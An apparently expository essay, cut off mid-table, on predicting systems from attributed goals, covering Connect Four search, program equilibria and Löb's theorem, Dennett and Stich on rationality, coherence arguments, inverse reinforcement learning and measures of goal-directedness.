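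Finally, a tool can answer "yes" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise. Such a tool is never wrong, though it is sometimes unhelpful. Alternatively, the programmer can supply the proof along with the program, since a proof can be checked mechanically even when it can't be found that way.

### What it costs to follow a search

Predicting a system from its code can be possible but take too long to be practical. For example, suppose a Connect Four program looks eight plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. With seven columns open at every ply, there are 7^8 = 5,764,801 lines of play. A person who traced one line every second, without sleeping, would need about 67 days to predict a single move.

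Suppose you have three discs in a row and the square that would complete the four is open. Knowing that the program's goal is to win, you can predict from a glance at the board that it will block you. If the program looked ten plies ahead instead of eight, the number of lines would rise to 282,475,249, but predicting the move from the goal would take no more work than before.

This prediction has exceptions. If the program can complete a four of its own, it will do that instead of blocking, which you can tell by looking at the board. A program that scores all losses alike might also fail to block if it faces a forced loss seven plies away, and you would have to go back to searching to rule that out.

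The comparison also depends on who does the calculating. Someone with a copy of the program and a few seconds to spare can predict its move better by running it than by reasoning from its goal. A computer that examines a million lines a second would finish the whole search in about six seconds, and it would predict the move in quiet positions too, where the goal often leaves several moves open. A well-written program takes even less time because, once it has found a good reply to a move, it can skip lines that cannot change the result. In the best case, that leaves 2 × 7^4 − 1 = 4,801 lines to examine.

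The goal is more useful to a player at the board, who has neither. A prediction from the goal, such as "It blocks an open three unless it can win first or is already lost," also applies to a huge number of positions that nobody has looked at yet, while each simulation covers one. A program that plans is therefore often easier to predict by its goal, even when its code is available.

### A goal that the machine doesn't contain

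Other machines take little computation to predict from their code, even when they look purposeful. Kaelbling and Rosenschein built robots using an approach called *situated automata*. The designer writes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. A compiler called Gapps turns these in advance into a list of conditions, each paired with an action. It then generates a circuit that checks the conditions in a fixed order and outputs the action for the first one that holds, so the finished robot need not contain the goal.

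One example is a robot that can talk and push blocks. Its designer wants it, in order of priority, not to crash, to get a certain block into room 3, and not to bother people. The robot pushes the block silently as long as it can. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing.

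The compiler fixed the trade-off between the importance of the block and the annoyance of the person before anyone switched the robot on, though an onlooker would probably say that the robot had weighed them itself. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a fixed goal of this sort "nothing more than a specification". They consider attributing the goal to the robot somewhat superfluous, though doing so may help the designer organise the work.

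The designer's goals predict this robot well in the situations the designer wrote rules for. But suppose the block is in the corner and everyone has gone home. A person who wanted the block in room 3 might look for a broom to hook it out. The robot can only push or ask, so unless its rules include a check for whether anyone is there, it will keep asking even though nobody can answer.

Even when the goal correctly predicts the result, it may not predict the steps. Kaelbling and Rosenschein also gave Gapps a problem with three toy blocks. The goal was to have block A on B and B on C before time 2, and the compiler produced five pairs of conditions and actions. Suppose B is already on C, nothing is on A or B, and the time is 0. Anyone predicting from the goal would expect the machine to put A on B. Two of the five conditions hold, however, and one of them leads to putting A on the table, which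 is acceptable because there is still time to put A on B afterwards. Which action comes first depends on the order of the conditions in the circuit, which the compiler chooses arbitrarily. A reader of the circuit can find out by checking at most five conditions, compared with millions of lines of play in the Connect Four search.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein allow for goals that change while the robot is running. A designer can build in the fixed goal of following orders and let the orders arrive through the robot's sensors. The robot then contains a representation of what it is currently trying to do, and the same circuit will behave differently under different orders. Predicting such a robot requires knowing its latest order, which is part of its input or stored state.

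### Programs that read each other's source

So far, a person has made the prediction, and it hasn't affected what the program does. Game theorists have also studied programs that predict each other. They usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is worth one more point whatever the other player does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

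Tennenholtz supposed that the players submit programs to choose for them, and that each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

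We can predict what this program will do by comparing two files, without understanding its opponent. Because the program's choice depends only on whether the files match, it treats programs differently even when they behave identically. Critch points out that it will defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, and that C++ and Python versions of it will defect against each other.

A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to find out what the opponent will do, but if the opponent does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. If that probability is 1 percent for both programs, the chain of simulations stops after a hundred programs on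 average. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same.

Instead of running its opponent, a program can try to prove what the opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

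When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. Neither has any instruction to go first, so it seems that both proof searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a maximum length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent predicted defection.

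The two programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, because of a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. By this theorem, if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □*A* → *A*, where □*A* means "there is a proof of *A*", then it can prove *A*.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The code of the second program gives □*A* → *B*, and the code of the first gives □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each, so

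□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*)

The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Both FairBots find such a proof and cooperate. This argument puts no limit on the length of the proofs, but Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the result also applies to programs that must finish.

The people who got this wrong had a complete program of a few lines, with no unknown sensors or faulty hardware. They went wrong because they tried to trace a circular process step by step when they needed a theorem about it. Simulation would not have helped either, because the programs in Critch and colleagues' paper look for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 strings of just 20 characters. Critch and colleagues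 note that a cleverer search could be far quicker, and that one that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

Thinking of the programs as having personalities also leads to wrong predictions. Critch and colleagues call their version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large limits on proof length *defect* against each other, by the same argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate. Many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC, because it seems nicer. It cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates. CUPOD's behavior also depends on its length limit. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD limited to 10 characters cooperates, because no proof is that short, while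 one limited to a billion characters finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a proof system in which swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs are mirror images, so with equal length limits their proof searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, yet CUPOD would defect, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, which is to defect for DUPOC and to cooperate for CUPOD. The result holds for every length limit, and the team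 checked it with the proof-verification software Lean.

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly determine for every possible opponent whether that opponent will cooperate. DUPOC doesn't have to, because it defects whenever its search for a proof of cooperation fails. As a result, it also defects against some opponents that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated for a short proof.

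Barasz and colleagues caution that much of this setup is artificial, above all the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Suppose a player shows its opponent FairBot's source code but runs a program that always defects. If the opponent is a real FairBot, it will correctly prove that the program it was shown would cooperate. It will then cooperate and get 0, because the other player is running a different program.

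## Stating an attributed goal so that evidence can count against it

A predictor can't work out a program's next move in Connect Four just from the goal of winning. To predict that the program will block your three in a row, the predictor must also attribute beliefs to it, such as that the three discs are there, and assume that it can drop a disc in the right column and is rational enough to see why it should. If the program doesn't block, the predictor can keep the goal and change one of the other assumptions. Perhaps the program misread the board, the column was jammed, or the program doesn't look far enough ahead. The predictor can also keep those assumptions and change the goal, by supposing that the program was trying to lose. Unless something limits these changes, no move could show that the description was wrong.

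### The boy at the lemonade stand

In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett writes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our assumptions about what the person knows ("he must not have heard") or how much weight the person gives to various goals. Only later do we question whether the person is rational.

Stich thinks this is wrong. If a neighbourhood boy at a lemonade stand gives him 2 cents too little change, Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

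All three explanations fit what happened, but they predict different things about the next sale. Suppose the lemonade costs 10 cents and the boy returned 13 cents from a quarter. If he believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents, he will return 13 cents from every quarter but give the right change from two dimes. If he is cheating by 2 cents a time, he will return 8 cents from two dimes instead of 10. If he is bad at sums, his mistakes will vary, and some will be in the customer's favour. Later sales can count against any of these explanations, as long as the customer picks one before buying another glass and doesn't switch afterwards.

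The boy is a problem for Dennett because the intentional stance treats a system as ideally rational, and an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. A boy who knows the price and the value of a quarter would therefore know the right change. Stich gives the more serious case of Oscar, an engineer whose job is to stop factory operations that might cause an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. Nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation needed a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the explosion. Anyone who assumed Oscar was ideally rational would have expected him to stop the operation.

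Otto, a junior employee at the same factory, has memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. Nobody would accept the excuse that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but it never occurred to him to act on it. We would look for a hidden motive or a missing belief, as Dennett says we do. Stich explains the difference by proposing that we measure other people against ourselves rather than an ideal, and we can imagine ourselves missing an unproved theorem but not ignoring the light.

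That habit is a poor guide to machines, whose mistakes may be unlike ours. When the Connect Four robot drops its disc onto your hand, an observer may well look for a motive, because no human player would make that mistake.

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we start from perfect rationality and revise downward "as circumstances dictate". When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, he says, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs the person has. He also grants, in another passage that Stich quotes, that people learn generalisations about each other's lapses, such as "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". He adds that such a generalisation, if rigorously supported, would become a prediction from the design stance or the physical stance.

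An alternative to insisting on the ideal is to define imperfect systems with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning and find out which best predicts a given person. Stich prefers this approach and finds it hinted at in Dennett's work. Dennett had doubts about it, and compared it to adding an official rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves.

The comparison may be fair if the question is what it means to believe something, but a tolerance rule is useful for prediction because it includes a number. "Revise downward as circumstances dictate" lets the predictor excuse any mistake. "He gets the change wrong about one time in three when the coins differ in value" limits which mistakes are allowed, and a day of correct change would count against it. Dennett is right that this is partly a rule description, but a goal description of the boy needs one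 to be usable.

### A goal that fits any behaviour

A predictor can also explain away every failed prediction by changing only the goal, if the goal can be any function of what happens. A goal chosen to fit whatever the system does is a *trivial attribution*. One example is the supposed desire of Dennett's lectern to stay at the centre of the civilised world. Such a goal can be found for every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random.

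Let a history *h* be a list of observations and actions, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂ and so on up to some final step. A deterministic policy *π* chooses each action from the observations so far. Define a utility function on histories:

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that *π* would choose at that point, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows *π* produces a history with utility 1, whatever it observes. No history has a higher utility, so *π* is optimal for *u* under any beliefs about the surroundings. If those beliefs give every sequence of observations some chance of occurring, *π* is the only optimal policy. Any other policy departs from *π* after some sequence of observations and scores 0 whenever that sequence occurs.

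Suppose the laser robot runs for three steps. At each step it sees an object whose blue value is above 180 (B) or not (N), and it either fires (F) or holds fire (H). Eight observation sequences and eight action sequences are possible, which makes 64 histories. The robot fires at B and holds fire at N, so *u* gives 1 to eight of these histories, one for each observation sequence. For the observations B, N, B, for instance, the actions F, H, F score 1 and the other seven action sequences score 0. If all eight observation sequences are equally likely, the robot's average utility is 1. A robot that differs only by holding fire at the last step of B, N, B averages 7/8, and one that always fires averages 1/8.

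The construction doesn't depend on the colour blue. Over three steps, a robot has to choose an action after each of two possible first observations, four possible pairs and eight possible triples. That makes 14 choices with two options each, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic policies, and the construction supplies a utility function for every one of them. Suppose we watch one run in which the robot sees B, N, B and does F, H, F. This settles three of the 14 choices and leaves 2^11 = 2,048 policies, each a perfectly rational way to pursue some goal. If the next run begins with N, the robot fires under half of these policies and doesn't under the other half. Knowing that the robot maximises a utility function doesn't help us predict which it will do, because we would already have to know the action to write down the right *u*.

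### Whether consistent choices imply a goal

This result matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. Somebody could lead it through the same three trades forever, collecting a penny each time, which philosophers call a money pump. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that ranking the gambles by average utility matches the agent's preferences. People in AI safety call such results coherence theorems. Some of these people inferred that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, since they would presumably avoid losing money in this way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behavior as consistently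 doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejected the inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He starts from a trivial result. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* puts it, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The theorems therefore exclude no behaviour, not even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

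The money pump is not conclusive either, because the agent may want what looks like a loss. In an essay for AI Impacts, Grace imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger. The passenger has paid to end up back at home but isn't worried, having wanted the trip itself. The twitching robot might likewise care about its whole history.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection, and the best reply to Shah, is to restrict the utility function. Suppose utility can depend only on the final state of the world, not on how it got there. Imagine a robot that goes from room A to room B, then to room C, then back to A, using one unit of battery for each move. If more battery is better and only the final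 room and battery level count, this trip can't be optimal for a robot that knows what its moves will do, because staying in A would have left it in the same place with three more units. If such a robot makes the trip anyway, this description of its goal is wrong.

The reply is compatible with Shah's claim, which is about what the theorems imply without further assumptions. The restriction is a further assumption, and anyone who uses it has to justify it for the system in question. It would be wrong for a cleaning robot whose owner wants it to pass through every room. But the reply does show how a restriction lets a goal description rule out behavior. Any behavior is consistent with the robot having some utility function, until we add that the function depends only on the robot's final room and battery.

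Grace replies to Shah differently, arguing that coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior. Her claim is about the direction in which systems are likely to change. Even if it is true, a predictor can't use it to infer what goal a particular system has now, or to rule out a strange one.

### Every policy has a goal, and usually many

The trivial result does not cover policies that choose at random, or how attributed beliefs should change as a system learns. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical framework that addresses both. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, meaning the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor values. The theorist asks which goals and beliefs would make that policy optimal.

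To attribute goals and beliefs to a system, the theorist couples its policy to a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. At every step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system can't observe. The attributed goal is always to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The teleo-environment represents the surroundings as the system supposedly believes them to be, which may be quite different from the real ones. If the policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the theorist may consistently attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

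Every policy has at least one such interpretation, because all policies are optimal if success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter requirement is that a teleo-environment *specifies* the policy, meaning that the policy is the only optimal one, so a predictor could work it out from the goal and beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that such a teleo-environment exists for every deterministic policy and no others.

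To see why a random policy can't be the only optimum, suppose a robot turns left with probability *p* and right otherwise. Its chance of success is the average

*p* × (chance if it always turns left) + (1 − *p*) × (chance if it always turns right)

An average of two numbers can equal the highest achievable chance only if both numbers do. Always turning left and always turning right must therefore each be as good as choosing at random.

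For a deterministic policy, the theorist can use surroundings in which any departure from the policy ends all further chance of success. Suppose the three-step laser robot has a one-half probability of success after each step, provided it has followed its policy exactly so far. Following the policy throughout gives a 7/8 chance of at least one success. Departing at the third step gives 3/4, at the second 1/2, and at the first 0. This differs from the utility function *u* above, which counted only following the policy at every step, but the same policy is optimal under both.

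The result about random policies changes for systems with limited abilities. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. She takes the first exit if she always exits and misses both if she never does. If she exits with probability *p*, she succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. This is the only optimal policy among those that use no memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that a goal can specify a random policy once the description includes a limit on memory.

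### Beliefs that depend on the goal

The beliefs attributed to a system should change as it observes more. In ordinary Bayesian filtering, the system assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of its surroundings and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. McGregor and colleagues found that their framework leads to a slightly different rule, which they illustrate with two environments, X and Y.

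Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. On the first step, it either succeeds and enters state X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters state Y. In X only action A brings another success, and in Y only action B brings success. The system's sensors can't distinguish X from Y. The optimal system chooses B, because its next action matters only if the first step failed. Choosing B gives an overall chance of 1, while A gives 0.9. People reason like this when they are unsure whether a message got through, and write the second message for someone who never received the first. Anyone who expected the system to seek success from its current state onward would predict A, because ordinary updating would leave it 90 percent sure that it is in X.

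To predict the system correctly, the theorist updates the beliefs attributed to it on its actions, its sensor values and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even though the system can't observe success and may already have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, because the beliefs attributed to the system depend on what counts as success. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after some steps is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. This can fail for systems with limited abilities, as it does for the absent-minded driver.

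The theorist could also describe the system's choice of B without this unusual updating. McGregor and colleagues show that one can change the teleo-environment so that success occurs at most once, and then update by the ordinary rule. In the first account, the system acts as if it were certain to be in Y. In the second, it acts as if X were far more likely but it had nothing left to gain there. Both accounts predict B, so observing B cannot show which is right.

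McGregor and colleagues call the result about deterministic policies a no-go theorem "in a sense", because one might have hoped to tell agents from other systems by some special feature of their behaviour. They concede that it will rarely if ever be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. Their framework can't yet rank permissible interpretations, and it doesn't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. They suspect that the form in which a system holds a belief matters for predicting its delays and errors. The same problem arises with the boy at the lemonade stand.

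### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour automatically. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises over time. A reward function gives a number to each state the system can be in. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies. If every state has the same reward, whether 0 or 5, every policy collects the same total, so the observed one is as good as any other.

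Ng and Russell excluded such solutions by preferring rewards under which any departure from the observed policy would greatly reduce the reward earned, and among these, rewards that are mostly small or zero. This preference is sensible, but the researchers supplied it rather than inferring it from the behaviour. Their method also assumes that the system acts optimally and that the researchers know how its surroundings respond to its actions.

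Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption of optimality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a policy into a reward function *R* and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose a Connect Four player has three moves, leading to a win, a draw and a loss, and it takes the win. We could describe it in at least three ways:

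- It is rational and its rewards for the three results are 1, ½ and 0, so it picks the highest.
- It is anti-rational and its rewards are −1, −½ and 0, so it picks the lowest.
- It follows a fixed rule that lists its move in every position, and it has no reward at all.

These descriptions agree on every move in every position, so watching more games can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest description doesn't work either. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner choose the worst option instead of the best takes only a few extra instructions, so the rational and anti-rational descriptions are almost equally simple.

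The fixed rule also does well on simplicity. Running a correct planner-reward pair produces the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The fixed rule is that description plus a note to ignore the reward. A realistic account of a person, which describes her wants and her mistakes in pursuing them separately, is probably longer, because it has to specify a division between the two that her behaviour alone doesn't determine.

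This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions as long as the system stays the same, since all three descriptions give the same forecast. It matters when someone changes one part. If an engineer replaces the player's planner with one that reliably picks the action with the highest reward, the player will still try to win if the first description was true, but will now try to lose if the second was. Someone who wants to help the player faces the same problem even before anything changes.

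Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. Dennett's presumption of rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational player before we observe any moves.

The 2,048 policies that fit a single run of the laser robot are a different problem, because they imply different future behaviour. Simplicity can help the predictor favour some of these policies over others, and numerical measures of goal-directedness make use of this. But a simplicity score for a goal means little until the predictor has decided which goals to compare.

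### Fixing the description before the test

The predictor can give a goal description content by writing down the allowed goals, the beliefs and the expected mistakes before looking at the behaviour that will test it. For the three-step laser robot, someone might allow only goals of this form:

utility = *v* × (blue objects destroyed) + *w* × (other objects destroyed) − 0.1 × (shots fired)

where *v* and *w* are each 0 or 1. They might add that the robot takes an object to be blue when the camera's blue value is above 180, that it believes every shot destroys its target, and that it makes no mistakes. Four goals remain, and they allow only four of the 16,384 policies. If the robot fires at B and then holds fire at N, only the goal with *v* = 1 and *w* = 0 is left, and it predicts the other 12 choices. A robot that made those choices by tossing a coin would match all of them only once in 4,096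 times. If the robot fires at one blue object and spares the next, all four goals are wrong.

The attributed beliefs must also be stated so that evidence can count against them. Someone who puts the colour-inverting lens on the robot without first deciding whether it goes by its camera or knows the true colours of things can explain any result. Dennett's default is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. This works fairly well for people, but Stich doubts that it can be made general. He asks whether a frog should believe that a passing fly is an insect, that it is food, or only that a flick of the tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. If the fly belongs to a species that gives frogs indigestion, should the frog know that? Someone predicting the frog can commit to "it takes any small moving thing to be good to eat" and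 see whether the frog refuses one, without settling what it ought to believe.

The predictor should also choose the test contexts in advance, and include some in which the rival descriptions disagree. Attributing the goal of destroying blue objects gave correct predictions in six of the eleven contexts in the laser robot's table. Anyone who picked the contexts afterwards could report only those six and claim a perfect record.

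A predictor may still revise a description that fails, but the failure that prompted the revision isn't evidence for the new description. Suppose the robot burns a piece of white gauze and the predictor now says that the robot wants to destroy blue things and white things. The new goal fits the gauze because the predictor chose it to fit. A magenta object, with RGB values of (255, 0, 255), would test the new goal. That goal predicts that the robot will leave the object alone, but the robot will fire at it.

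## Scoring a goal against a plain rule on recorded behaviour

A predictor who has written down the allowed goals, beliefs and mistakes can score how well they predict a recording of the system's behaviour. This score means little on its own, because a simple rule might predict the behaviour just as well. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) score goals and rules on the same recording and calculate the probability that a goal is the better description. They call a system an agent if a goal describes it better and a device if a rule does.

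### Turning two descriptions into a probability

The recording lists the system's inputs and the actions it took. A description scores well if it gives those actions a high probability. For example, a rule that gives each of ten recorded moves a probability of 0.9 gives the whole run a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Guessing at random among four possible moves gives the same run a probability of about one in a million.

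The predictor lists the rules that the system might be following and gives each rule *r* a weight *w*ᵣ, so that the weights add up to 1. Together, the rules give the recorded actions the probability

*R* = Σ *w*ᵣ × *P*(actions | inputs, rule *r*)

This is an average, so adding rules that are incompatible with the recording lowers it. If the predictor allows a thousand equally weighted rules and only one is compatible with the recording, *R* is at most one in a thousand, however well that rule fits.

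The predictor then does the same for goals. For each goal *g*, they work out the best action at every step, which requires a model of the surroundings. They assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Together, the goals give the recorded actions the probability

*G* = Σ *w*_g × *P*(actions | inputs, goal *g*)

Before looking at the recording, the predictor gives rules and goals a probability of one half each. By Bayes' rule,

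*P*(goal | recording) = ½*G* / (½*R* + ½*G*) = *G* / (*R* + *G*)

*R* and *G* are tiny for long recordings, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7.

### Rules and goals in a gridworld

The system in the experiments is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and the method classifies them by whether they look more like pursuing a balloon or reacting to whatever is in front of the triangle.

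In Orseau and colleagues' class of rules, the next move depends only on the last move and on the cell ahead, which can contain a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, rules without randomness. To allow for randomness, they give each situation its own unknown probabilities for the four moves and average over all possible values. If the triangle has been in a situation *n* times and made a certain move on *k* of them, the predicted probability of that move next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

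Suppose the triangle loops through four open cells for 25 steps. It keeps returning to the same four situations, three of them six times and one of them seven times. Making the same move six times in one situation has a probability of

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84

and a seventh repetition lowers this to 1/120. The whole run therefore has a probability of (1/84)³ × 1/120, with a negative logarithm of 18.08. The published figure for a triangle running in circles for 25 steps is 18.01.

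The class contains four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of ¼. The method averages over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. If the triangle takes the single best step towards a balloon *T* times in a row, that balloon's goal gives the run a probability of 1/(*T* + 1), the average of (1 − ε)^*T*. When two steps are equally good, the goal splits the probability between them.

| What the triangle does | Rule | Goal | Odds |
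|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a rule |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for a goal |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for a goal |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a rule |
| Switches from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for a goal |
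| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a rule |

The odds come from the difference between the two scores. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so *G*/*R* is *e*^6.85, or about 944. This makes the probability that a goal is the better description 944/945, or 0.999. For the wall-following triangle, the paper gives a result equivalent to odds of about 31 million to 1, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. The table uses the likelihoods, but both results strongly favour a rule.

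On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. A goal still scores better than a rule about the cell ahead, because even an inefficient route to a distant balloon contains many steps in the right direction, and no such rule predicts those steps as well.

Attributing one of the four goals to the circling triangle predicts its moves worse than guessing does. The goal scores 37.48, while treating all four moves as equally likely at each of 25 steps scores 25 × ln 4 = 34.7, and lower scores are better.

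For the random triangle, both descriptions do worse than guessing, which would score about 139 over 100 steps. The rule's 12 to 1 lead doesn't mean that the triangle follows a rule. The triangle happened to go right all four times it had just moved up and faced a wall, so the class of rules would give another move right a probability of 5/8. The method only compares rules with goals. If "it moves at random" were a third option with equal prior probability, its final probability would be about 95 percent.

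When a goal predicts behaviour better than a plain rule, that is also not evidence that the system plans, as the Connect Four player with a lookup table showed. Orseau and colleagues make the same point with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, whose policy network plays well even without searching ahead.

### Comparing a goal with chance

Someone without a suitable list of rules can compare a goal's predictions with guessing instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The paper defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions well by supposing it is optimising that function.

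They need a prediction for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it with the most random actions, meaning the highest entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice, such a policy takes action *a* with probability

*p*_β(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(β*U*(*b*))

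Here *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum covers all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the system chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to choose the best. If *n* actions are available at each decision, the score is

max over β of the average of Σ [ln *p*_β(action taken) − ln(1/*n*)]

The sum covers the decisions in one run, and the average covers the runs that the system's policy would produce.

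Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and takes the turn that leads to cheese 90 percent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, the best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.2, because it makes the predicted probability of the better turn 0.9 as well. The score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln ½ = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 = 0.37

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that turns at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. If 18 of 20 turns lead to cheese, the goal gives the recording a probability about 1,570 times higher than guessing does.

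A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They note that one could give such mice a negative score instead. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, since halving β cancels this.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of actions available at each, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

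### When nobody knows the goal

A predictor who doesn't know the utility function can search a class of candidates and keep the highest score. The class must be restricted, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score from a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let utility depend on chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, but not on actions. For the mouse, there are then three cases to try: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

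They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each size. They scored each policy with the true reward and with the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

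| Goal squares | Score with the true reward | Score with the best function found |
|---|---|---|
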